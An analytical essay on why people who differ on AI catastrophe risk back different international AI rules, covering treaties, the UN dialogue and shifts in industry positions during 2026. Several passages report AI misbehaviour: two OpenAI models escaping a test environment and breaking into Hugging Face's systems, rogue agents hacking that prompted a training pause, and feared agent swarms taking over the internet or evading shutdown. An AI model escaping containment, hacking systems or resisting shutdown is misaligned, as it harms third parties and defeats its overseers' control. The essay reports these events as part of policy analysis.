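How someone ranks the dangers also depends on how much moral weight they give people who don't exist yet. If only people now living count, a war that killed two billion of them would be about a quarter as bad as extinction. For someone who gives future generations equal weight, the same war might matter far less than a permanent tyranny if the survivors could rebuild.

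Jones's *γ* is partly factual and partly moral. Economists can measure how much danger people accept for higher pay, but miners who take dangerous jobs mainly risk their own lives. Wage data can't settle whether a government may use the same figure to risk everyone's lives, including those of people in other countries who had no say.

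## Why do some people who think catastrophe unlikely want binding international rules?

Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% has little to gain from a treaty against it, but may still want binding rules for AI for reasons that don't depend on the risk of extinction. Police forces, employers and armies already use AI in ways that hurt people, and most countries have little influence over how a few American and Chinese companies build it.

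Few of the people who make these arguments have published a p(doom). Some openly doubt the extinction scenarios, some don't discuss them, and some take them seriously but argue for binding rules on other grounds. Their examples show that a person can want such rules without having a high p(doom), but not that people with low estimates usually do.

### Discrimination, surveillance and labour abuse

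In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, replied that the letter focused on imaginary minds and ignored the real harms done by companies that exploited workers, took people's data and concentrated power in a few hands. They wanted regulation that would make companies disclose how they build their systems and answer for the results.

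That argument supports binding rules, but national rules would be enough for some harms. A country can stop its own welfare office from using a biased algorithm regardless of what other countries do. It has much less power over a foreign company that hires its citizens through contractors to label training data, or one that sells spyware to a neighboring government.

Two networks of civil society groups from developing countries, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, argued for international rules in July 2026. In a joint statement described by Lean (2026) in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, they object to the "devalued, dehumanizing labor" behind AI models and to the minerals, land, energy and water that the industry takes from poorer countries. They want governments to adopt a proposed UN treaty on human rights abuses by companies, and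 to make sure it covers the whole data and AI supply chain. They also want a global moratorium on selling or using the kinds of AI that most threaten human rights, such as spyware, social scoring and systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical traits.

They call it a moratorium, but unlike the pause that Scher and colleagues propose, it would let a company train a model of any size, provided nobody sold or used the model for the forbidden purposes.

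### Autonomous weapons

The two networks' moratorium would also cover AI-driven autonomous weapons. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has sought a binding ban on them for years, and in 2023 he asked governments to agree by 2026 to prohibit weapons that operate without human control. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that he renewed his call for controls in Geneva in July. Guterres has also warned about larger dangers from AI, but someone who is sure that humans will always control the machines can still oppose letting one decide whom to kill.

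Weapons need international rules more than welfare algorithms do, because an army that gives up a useful weapon may lose to one that keeps it. Supporters of a weapons ban therefore face the same problems of trust and inspection as supporters of a treaty on superintelligence.

Promises by AI companies are a weak substitute for such a treaty. In June 2026 Donald Trump signed a memorandum ordering the government to end its contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products. The memorandum also ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days.

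### Rules written by a few companies

Amodei's September plan drew objections from people who agreed that AI needs rules but didn't want the leading companies to write them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks all three of Amodei's steps are potentially good ideas but objects that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself.

Amodei had compared outside evaluators with the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that banks have those supervisors only because the government requires them, and that they are effective because it can impose enormous fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who earned $80,000 for similar work alongside its staff would eventually apply to join Anthropic. One who earned $400,000 would probably depend on money from people with a stake in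 the company. Karpf expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraudulent accounts it approved.

He accepts that Amodei's worry is sincere, but points out that it hasn't led Anthropic to delay its stock market listing. He wants government enforcement, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable. His argument doesn't depend on how likely catastrophe is. Someone who thinks it very likely has at least as much reason to care about these concerns, since a captured evaluator could miss a model that is about to escape control.

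Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, is more openly sceptical of catastrophe. Kervin (2026) reports in *AI companies need to show their work* that Gomez challenged doomsday predictions at a conference. But in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Gomez wrote that "AI needs guardrails" and that he did not downplay the risks. He was especially worried that cyberattacks are getting cheaper faster than defences are improving. He objected to a few Silicon Valley companies seeking an exemption from competition law so that they could set safety standards and the speed of progress for everyone, which he called a cartel.

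Gomez compared it with the credit-rating business. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings, so it gave official status to three firms, without publishing criteria for how others could earn it. Bond issuers paid for the ratings. There were still only three such firms 25 years later, and they later gave their top grade to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

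This example also weakens Karpf's remedy, because the rating firms had the government's backing and failed anyway. A legal mandate doesn't help much if companies pay their own evaluators, or if nobody else is allowed to compete for the job. An international body that certified AI models would need to avoid both mistakes.

Gomez has an interest in the outcome too. Cohere competes with the companies he accuses, and sells AI to banks and defence ministries that may not want to depend on them. He does support international cooperation. After the G7 summit in June, he said that leaders and executives had largely agreed that democracies should coordinate their standards and regulation, according to Fortune (2026). He also sits on the AI for Good Global Commission, whose roughly 44 members include UN officials, company executives and heads of state from countries such as Rwanda and Estonia. But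 governments can coordinate standards without binding themselves, so Gomez is better evidence that someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely can want rules than that such a person wants a treaty.

### Unequal access

For many developing countries, the main problem is having too little AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities as concentrated mainly in the United States and China. A UN scientific panel reported in July that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, which leaves roughly 10% for everyone else.

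The South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, calls AI "first and foremost a development issue". In the South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), it asks for:

- a duty to share AI knowledge and technology with poorer countries, along with help in using it
- a Global Fund on AI to pay for infrastructure
- national control over data that companies use for training, and a fair share of the benefits
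- support for open-source AI, so that countries can adapt it to their own languages and avoid depending on one supplier
- an equal voice in setting standards.

These demands are international because the chips and the money are in other countries, so a country without chips can't solve its problem by passing a law. The South Centre wants binding duties for countries that have the technology, but considerable freedom for those that don't. It asks that national rules be compatible without being identical, and that each country keep room to experiment.

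Some people in rich countries share the concern. In its June 2026 survey, Pew Research Center found that 51% of Americans expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, while 7% expected AI to narrow it. Among Democrats, 60% expected a wider gap, compared with 45% of Republicans. Pew didn't ask whether the United States should do anything about the gap.

### The Council of Europe's convention

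Governments have written one binding treaty on AI, although it isn't yet in force. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The reasons given in the treaty's preamble include discrimination, unlawful surveillance, censorship and threats to democracy. The preamble doesn't mention extinction or loss of control.

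Countries that join must:

- make sure that AI systems respect human rights, including privacy and equality, and that nobody uses them to undermine elections, courts or other democratic institutions
- give people whose rights a system significantly affects enough information to challenge its decisions, and somewhere to complain
- identify, reduce and monitor risks, and where appropriate require tests before anyone first uses a system and again after major changes
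- consider banning or suspending any use they think incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law
- set up independent oversight, and report to the other parties within two years and regularly after that.

The Council of Europe's AI convention leaves much to each government's discretion, and the biggest choice is how to treat private companies. A government has to apply the convention to its own agencies and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, it can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the European Union said it would apply the principles through its AI Act. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* quotes the Council's parliamentary assembly regretting that the text does not cover public and private actors equally. The EU has since postponed the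 AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, so its commitment will take longer to have much effect.

The exemptions matter more to anyone worried about catastrophe. The convention doesn't cover national defence, and governments needn't apply it to AI that protects their national security. It also leaves out research on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company or an army could therefore build a superintelligence largely outside the convention. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, that superintelligence might kill everyone before most of the rules applied to it.

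The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified the convention by late October 2026. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU isn't a member, so at least four more parties must ratify, including three members. The convention would take effect just over three months after that, on 1 April 2027 if all four ratified in December 2026.

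The slow ratification shows that a treaty about familiar harms isn't necessarily easy to conclude, even with so many exemptions. It is weaker evidence of how much governments care, since ratification often takes years and EU member states have mostly left this treaty to the EU.

### What the UN dialogue produced

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could take part, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers.

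In the more than 1,500 written submissions that arrived beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop, use and govern AI themselves. Most of the other groups, which included companies, academics and civil society, ranked safety first. Their ranking doesn't show that they feared a catastrophe, because "safety" can cover everything from harm to children to human extinction. The difference between the groups suggests that a diplomat who wants most of the world's governments to sign an AI treaty will have to offer them more than protection from danger.

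The dialogue imposed no obligations. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas of "emerging convergence" in the co-chairs' summary: AI offers great promise but has wide-ranging effects; countries are divided by unequal infrastructure, skills and computing power; everyone should respect human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and especially protect children; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Governments as different as those of the United States and China can accept all four without changing what they do.

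Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, who led the UN's scientific panel, declined to recommend any policies because they thought doing so would politicize the panel's evidence. Bengio had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. The American government sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

At a later discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize, several participants were fairly positive about the Geneva session, and more than one called it the first real chance for governments of developing countries to shape global AI governance. Others found it abstract. The UN has authorized only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Separately, 29 countries have signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and presents as a way to help countries build their own AI. No Western countries and few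 African ones had joined, and participants thought the organization was more about appearances than clear commitments.

### Sceptics who oppose new limits

A low estimate of catastrophic risk doesn't determine which policy someone prefers any more than a high one does. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt the extinction scenarios but prefer a very different response in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, roughly as electricity did, because organizations are slow to reorganize around a new tool even when it improves quickly. They don't argue for a low p(doom), because they think nobody has a sound basis for such a number.

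Narayanan and Kapoor contrast non-proliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI, with resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, for example through stronger cyberdefences, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They favour resilience, partly because non-proliferation gets harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. They also think non-proliferation would make society more fragile, because if everyone depended on a few companies' models, a single flaw could affect them all. In addition, the purpose of a model's output isn't always clear from the request. A request for a persuasive email might come from a marketer or a fraudster, so it makes more sense to catch the fraud with email filters.

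Narayanan and Kapoor share the fear of concentrated power that motivates many supporters of binding rules, but they think strict limits on AI would concentrate power further. Their approach also needs little international agreement, since each country can strengthen its own hospitals, banks and software. It does less for people whose problems depend on decisions made in other countries. Defenses such as better email filters don't raise the wages of people who label data for foreign companies or help poor countries get chips.

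Their argument about slow adoption is weaker if AI speeds up its own development inside a few companies, because that doesn't require the rest of the economy to adopt it. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, gives reasons to expect only a modest acceleration. AI can automate only a narrow part of research, each additional AI agent contributes less than the last, and companies face political obstacles and shortages of resources. Lambert says the step from recent incidents to extinction "feels very religious". He is less sure about self-improvement, and says a fundamental breakthrough would make him expect something more unpredictable. He also recalls the safety debates of 2023 and 2024 as a threat to open-source AI over risks that did not appear when predicted. People who remember the debates this way have a reason to distrust new controls, apart from any concerns about China or the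 burdens of a treaty.

David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, is further from the supporters of binding rules. In August 2025, he argued that predictions of a sudden leap to superintelligence had been wrong, because the leading models were converging in ability instead of one pulling ahead. He also accuses Anthropic of spreading fear for its own benefit. In July, he and two other officials had signed America's AI Action Plan, which criticizes the UN, the G7 and other bodies for promoting burdensome regulation and allowing Chinese companies to influence standards. Lean describes the plan's approach as deregulation to preserve American dominance.

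Gomez and Sacks both doubt the predictions of doom and suspect the leading companies of exploiting them. Gomez concludes that more people should help write the rules, while Sacks wants fewer rules, especially from international bodies. This fits Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that people's general attitude to international cooperation predicts whether they want international rules for AI.

### Could both groups support the same treaty?

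People who fear catastrophe and people who care more about present harms both distrust companies' voluntary promises, but they would mostly regulate different things.

| | Treaty against catastrophe | Treaty on harms and access |
|---|---|---|
| What it would regulate | Chips, large training runs and some research | How people use and sell AI, how companies treat workers and data, and how countries share the technology |
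| When the rules would apply | Before a dangerous model exists | Mostly once someone sells or uses a system |
| Who would have to join | Every country that could build such a model, above all the United States and China | The countries where the companies are based, and those that would pay |
| Who would enforce it | International inspectors, with sanctions against violators | Mainly national courts and regulators |
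| Military AI | Included | Included in the proposed weapons bans, but outside the Council of Europe's convention |
| Open models | Forbidden above a limit | Encouraged |

People who think catastrophe unlikely but want binding rules agree most with people who fear catastrophe on testing and narrow bans. Amodei's suggestion that rival countries test models before release resembles the clause in the Council of Europe's convention on testing before first use. He wants to test for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, while the convention covers rights, but one set of tests could cover both. A ban on autonomous weapons would also appeal to both groups, since a misaligned AI would be more dangerous if it already controlled weapons.

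The convention could be a starting point. Its preamble allows for further treaties on specific issues, and its parties will meet to consider additions. It already requires parties to share information about serious risks that arise in research, though it exempts most research from its other rules. An additional agreement could limit the largest training runs. But governments would first have to accept inspections and give up the exemptions for defence and national security. China would also have to join an agreement that European governments largely designed around their own idea of human rights.

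The hardest conflict is over open models. The South Centre sees them as a way to avoid depending on foreign companies, while people who fear catastrophe worry that nobody can recall them after discovering a danger and that any user can remove their safeguards. In July 2026 most of the biggest AI companies backed a letter by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in favour of open-weight models (Nichols, 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*). Cohere signed it, but Anthropic didn't.

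A treaty could let companies publish any model below an agreed limit and forbid everyone to build anything above it. That would satisfy both sides for a while, since today's models would stay available. But the limit would have to fall as algorithms improved, and the treaty would eventually forbid the smaller models that poorer countries can afford to train. Developing countries might also see it as a way to preserve an unequal distribution of computing power, since 90% of that of the largest machines is in two countries.

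Computing power may be easier to agree on. The two networks of civil society groups want a "global facility for public compute", a network of research centres that scientists from developing countries could use. Scher and colleagues want every large group of chips kept in a monitored facility. The same centres could serve both purposes, because inspectors can watch a few shared sites more easily than hundreds of private ones. Researchers there could train models for medicine or local languages if they stayed below the cap.

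Two governments that disagree about the probability of catastrophe could still both gain from a treaty that combines what each wants. Suppose a government that fears catastrophe values a verified cap on training at +10 and a fund for poorer countries at −1, because it would have to pay. A developing country values the cap at −2 and the fund at +5. Each would reject a treaty that contained only what the other wanted, but a treaty with both parts is worth +9 to the first and +3 to the second.

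If the treaty offered a right to download the most powerful models instead of the fund, the worried government might value that right at −12, because it would defeat the purpose of the cap. The whole treaty would then be worth −2 to that government. So the two groups can trade money, chips and votes for a cap on training, but not the models the cap is meant to prevent.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a precedent. Most countries gave up nuclear weapons under it in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. Many of them complain that the nuclear powers haven't kept that promise. Developing countries would have good reason to ask for a say in how the inspectors used their powers, and for the fund and the computing centres before they accepted a cap.

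## When people changed their position in 2026, what had changed?

Gomez and Sacks differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show what causes anyone's views on AI policy. Comparing one person's views a few months apart is more informative, because their temperament, training and politics have probably stayed much the same. If their preferred policy changes, the cause must be something more recent.

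Several prominent people and one company changed what they said about slowing AI in 2026. Most of the reasons they gave were a higher estimate of the risk, shorter timelines (expecting very powerful AI sooner), a new view of what rivals would do, or a new view of what is politically possible.

| Date in 2026 | Who | New position | What had changed, by their own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic | No longer promises to pause alone | View of rivals and of politics |
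| 4 June | Anthropic | Expects it would pause if other leading developers verifiably did | Timelines |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies | The US government should help create the means to slow AI | Unclear for most of them |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei | Companies must slow down | Timelines and risk |
| 12 September | Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis | Amodei is broadly right | Unclear |
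| 18 November | Dan Hendrycks | An indefinite pause on the biggest training runs | View of politics |

### Anthropic's two changes

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development if its models were about to reach a new level of danger and it didn't have adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026 without claiming that the danger had shrunk. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate was "anti-regulatory", and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone.

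Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues mainly that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. So it gave up a safety commitment because of a forecast about its competitors, while still describing the risk as potentially catastrophic.

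In June, Anthropic seemed to reverse its position. In *When AI builds itself*, it wrote that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The main reason was how quickly AI was taking over AI research. The typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, mostly written by Claude, though the company warned that this overstated the gain in productivity. The length of tasks AI could reliably complete had been doubling about every four months, instead of every seven.

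These are reasons to expect self-improving AI sooner, but the June position was partly a continuation of the February policy, which already included commitments that would apply if Anthropic could be confident that its competitors were doing the same. A company that will pause only when others do looks reckless while it expects them to race and cautious once it proposes a deal, even though its rule hasn't changed. The main change in June was an offer to help develop the verification that such a deal would need.

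However, Anthropic didn't always wait for its rivals. By early September, it had paused some of its own training after hacks by rogue AI agents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

### The employees' statement

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number soon passed 1,200. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

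The statement gives shorter timelines as its main reason, since the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Nolan also thinks a recent incident alarmed people inside the companies. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

But signing a statement doesn't show that a person has changed their mind, and nobody recorded what these employees thought in January. Their published comments point to different causes. Stephanie Chan of Google, who has worked in AI for a decade, wrote that the speed of AI progress had surprised her every few months, which suggests that her timelines had shortened. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, had a political reason for signing, which was that the statement would help establish "common knowledge"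 that companies might need to coordinate. The Google engineer Robert O'Callahan wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he signed simply because he agreed with the statement, and he may have agreed with it for years.

### Nine hours in September

Amodei said he was convinced to call for pacing by the Hugging Face break-in and by AI advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, as it helped to build its own successors. The break-in did minimal damage, but he feared that within 6–12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

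The first reason is a shorter timeline and the second is evidence of a higher risk. This is the clearest case from 2026 of someone who became more alarmed and then wanted more restraint, so it counts against the causal claim that changing people's view of the danger doesn't change which policies they support. He didn't give a new p(doom), so the size of the increase is unknown. His earlier range of 10–25% was wide enough that his estimate could have risen considerably and still been within it.

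He had also come to believe that extra time would be far more useful now than in 2023, and he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This change doesn't fit any of the four kinds. Someone who shared this belief could have opposed a slowdown in 2023 and supported one in 2026 with the same p(doom), because the same delay would now reduce the risk by more.

Amodei's rivals responded quickly to his essay. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he published it at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis endorsed the general direction at 7 p.m.

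Three people who already knew about the break-in are unlikely to have all revised their estimates of catastrophe in one day. They had probably reached their views earlier and found it easier to state them once a competitor had spoken first. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published similar proposals for regulation by mid-July. Later that month Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Hassabis and Amodei had both suggested early in the year that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

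If so, the change on 12 September was in their expectations of what competitors would do. But neither Altman nor Hassabis gave that as a reason. Altman said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and Hassabis spoke of a "critical moment", which is too vague to show his reason.

Musk is even harder to classify. He signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, then launched his own AI company the same year. Berkowitz nevertheless describes his endorsement as a shock, because he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*, notes that he was voicing similar fears long before September, so his estimate of the danger may not have changed.

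Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang saw the same events that summer and still rejected a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg argued that each company already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and would face "significant liability" if it didn't. Huang said market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. The break-in was public, so ignorance of it can't explain why they disagreed with Amodei. They may have trusted companies to control their own models, or had more to lose from a slowdown.

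### Hendrycks gives up on narrow rules

Hendrycks changed his position the most. In 2025 he and his co-authors rejected a voluntary halt and proposed that rival powers deter each other with threats of sabotage. By November 2026 he wanted an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs.

His explanation was almost entirely political. Constantin reported him saying that he used to favour narrow technical rules, but AI companies had blocked them for years, so "we're going to need a more blunt intervention". He also thought the midterm elections had shown how strongly voters felt about AI, and that this gave politicians in Washington room to discuss a pause openly.

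His estimate of the risk may have risen, but the reasons he gave would support this position even if it hadn't. He had already written in 2025 that people would probably lose control of AI if they let recursive self-improvement run at full speed. His reported remarks leave out China. He didn't explain whether he now thought inspectors could overcome his 2025 objection to unverified treaties, or whether he would accept an American pause without China.

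### Did commercial interest come first?

People don't always know why they changed their minds, or tell the truth about it. Perhaps they adopt the position that suits them and then find beliefs to justify it.

David Sacks had left his job as Trump's AI adviser in March but still chaired the president's council of science advisers. On the night of 12 September, he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to show they were sincere by slowing down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election trick. He also told them to stop asking for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He opposed any approval process that would replace product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause.

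A company's response to the dare to slow down alone is stronger evidence about its sincerity if it accepts than if it refuses. An insincere company would probably refuse, but so might a sincere one that expected less careful rivals to overtake it. If, for illustration, 30% of sincere companies and 10% of insincere ones would accept, accepting would triple the odds that a company was sincere, while refusing would lower them by only about a fifth.

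Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to stop work on superintelligence, which he said they were free to do. Both took steps that fell short of that. They agreed to let in outside evaluators, and Anthropic had already paused some of its training. Altman announced that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, although companies also delay stock market listings for reasons they don't disclose.

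Anthropic had more to gain from a slowdown in September than it would have had if it were trailing its competitors. Karpf points out that it was winning the AI race, had eked out two consecutive profitable quarters, and was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a $30 trillion market. If everyone slowed down equally, the leader would keep its place. Amodei himself said one advantage of coordinated pacing was that developers wouldn't have to sacrifice their commercial position.

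The June proposal raised similar suspicions. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the proposal came days after Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing at a valuation near $1 trillion. The timing suggests a possible financial motive, but it isn't clear whether a warning would help or hurt the listing. It might persuade investors that the technology is extraordinarily powerful, or make them worry that the company will grow more slowly.

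Commercial interest can explain almost every move of the year, which makes it a weaker explanation. It fits February because Anthropic dropped a promise that might have cost it a lot of money. It fits September because Anthropic was then ahead. Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind, supported pacing, perhaps because the leader would have to slow down too. But Meta was also behind, and Zuckerberg opposed it. Since commercial interest can explain both support and opposition from companies in the same position, some other belief or motive is needed to explain why they differed. Huang is a simpler case, since Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if AI companies slowed down.

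O'Callahan believes that everyone he knows who signed the July statement is sincere, and suspects that some critics look for ulterior motives because it would be disturbing if people in the industry really believed things were this serious. He may well be right about his colleagues, but people can sincerely believe something partly because it suits them, so their sincerity doesn't rule out the influence of money. Politics may also have mattered, since the midterm elections were less than two months away and some members of Congress wanted to force a pause. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by someone else.

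### Loyalty and belonging

People can also have non-financial interests in a position. They tend to share the views of their colleagues and friends, and publicly disagreeing with an employer can be risky.

The copy of the July signatures in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows that Anthropic employees provided 533 of the first 1,134, or 47%. OpenAI followed with 330, Google with 191 and Meta with 62, although Google and Meta are much bigger companies. We can't tell from these counts whether Anthropic's employees influenced one another or whether people who already worried about AI were more likely to take a job there.

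Signing was also easier at Anthropic and OpenAI, which had officially endorsed the statement. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed on the same day that Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Company loyalty clearly didn't decide the matter for Zhao, but it may have kept others quiet, since nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names.

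Hendrycks's ties to the industry changed at about the same time as the policy he supported. The moderator of his November panel said Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours before the event. He might have left so that he could call for a pause, or his advisory work might previously have led him to ask for less than a pause. We can't tell from the date he left when he changed his mind.

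In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse studied how beliefs become attached to one another. He used "constraint" to mean how well we can predict a person's other beliefs from one of them. Constraint would be high if we could predict which treaty someone wanted from their p(doom).

Converse compared how closely opinions on different issues were associated among 1958 candidates for the US Congress and among ordinary Americans. On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one, the average association between opinions on different domestic issues was 0.53 for the candidates and 0.23 for the public. The association between opinions on domestic and foreign issues was weaker, at 0.25 for the candidates and 0.11 for the public.

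He thought logic explained only part of this. A few people who think a lot about politics combine ideas into packages, and others learn from them which ideas belong together. Politicians hear the packages constantly and have reasons to defend them. Most voters pay less attention, so they may pick up one idea without learning that it is meant to go with another.

People who work on AI safety are much more like Converse's candidates than his voters. They read the same essays and often know one another, so we would expect their beliefs to be more closely correlated with each other than the public's are. The clusters of belief that Field found among AI experts fit this. But Bullock and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between perceived risk and support for bans among ordinary Americans. Averaging several similar questions tends to raise a correlation, so this figure isn't directly comparable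 with Converse's. A ban may also be such an obvious response to danger that people make the connection without being taught it. The choice between a treaty and a national project is less obvious, so people may depend more on what others in their circle think.

High constraint also wouldn't prove that fear of AI causes support for a policy. Someone who joins a new circle of friends may pick up both a high p(doom) and a belief in treaties from them, and the two would then be correlated even if neither caused the other. But identity probably doesn't explain everything, because leaders of companies that had feuded for years agreed within nine hours, and Altman and Musk both took the side of a competitor that day.

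### Experiments on changing beliefs

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by deliberately changing people's beliefs. The Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares comes closest to doing this. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. The mean estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe rose by six points, and the share who strongly agreed that the danger should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

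How much people moved depended on how much they already knew:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Only ten people called themselves experts and only two of them changed their estimates, so the last row could easily be due to chance. The other rows suggest that an hour of argument can change newcomers' estimates considerably but has less effect on people who have heard the arguments before. People like Amodei had known the arguments for years, so new events are a more likely explanation for their change of mind in 2026 than arguments alone.

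Kestin and Soares had no comparison group that skipped the talk, and some people may have given higher answers because they had just listened to a speaker who wanted them to. Kestin and Soares also did not ask which policies people wanted.

The Forecasting Research Institute instead studied people who already held firm views. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it brought together 22 forecasters and experts for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the worried participants and 0.12% among the sceptics, most of whom were forecasters with excellent records on other questions.

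The two sides exchanged arguments and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. Neither moved much towards the other. One of the most useful questions they found was whether evaluators would show that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the best questions would, on average, close only about one point of the roughly 20-point gap between them.

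The two groups were much closer about the distant future. When asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of outcomes, including a major fall in population or well-being, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the worried group 40%. So part of the disagreement was about how soon AI could do such damage. A sceptic who expects the danger in several centuries has no reason to want an emergency halt now, but might support slower institutions that would last. The collaboration measured forecasts and didn't test whether they led to such policy preferences.

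An experiment on policy preferences would need to test at least two kinds of new information. Researchers could randomly give some people evidence that AI is more dangerous than they thought, others evidence that inspectors can catch cheaters, and a third group neither. They would then ask everyone to choose between a verified treaty, a national AGI project and no new rules. If the first kind of evidence mostly made people want more restraint and the second mostly moved them from the national project to the treaty, that would separate the effects of perceived danger and confidence in inspections, which changed together for nearly everyone in 2026.
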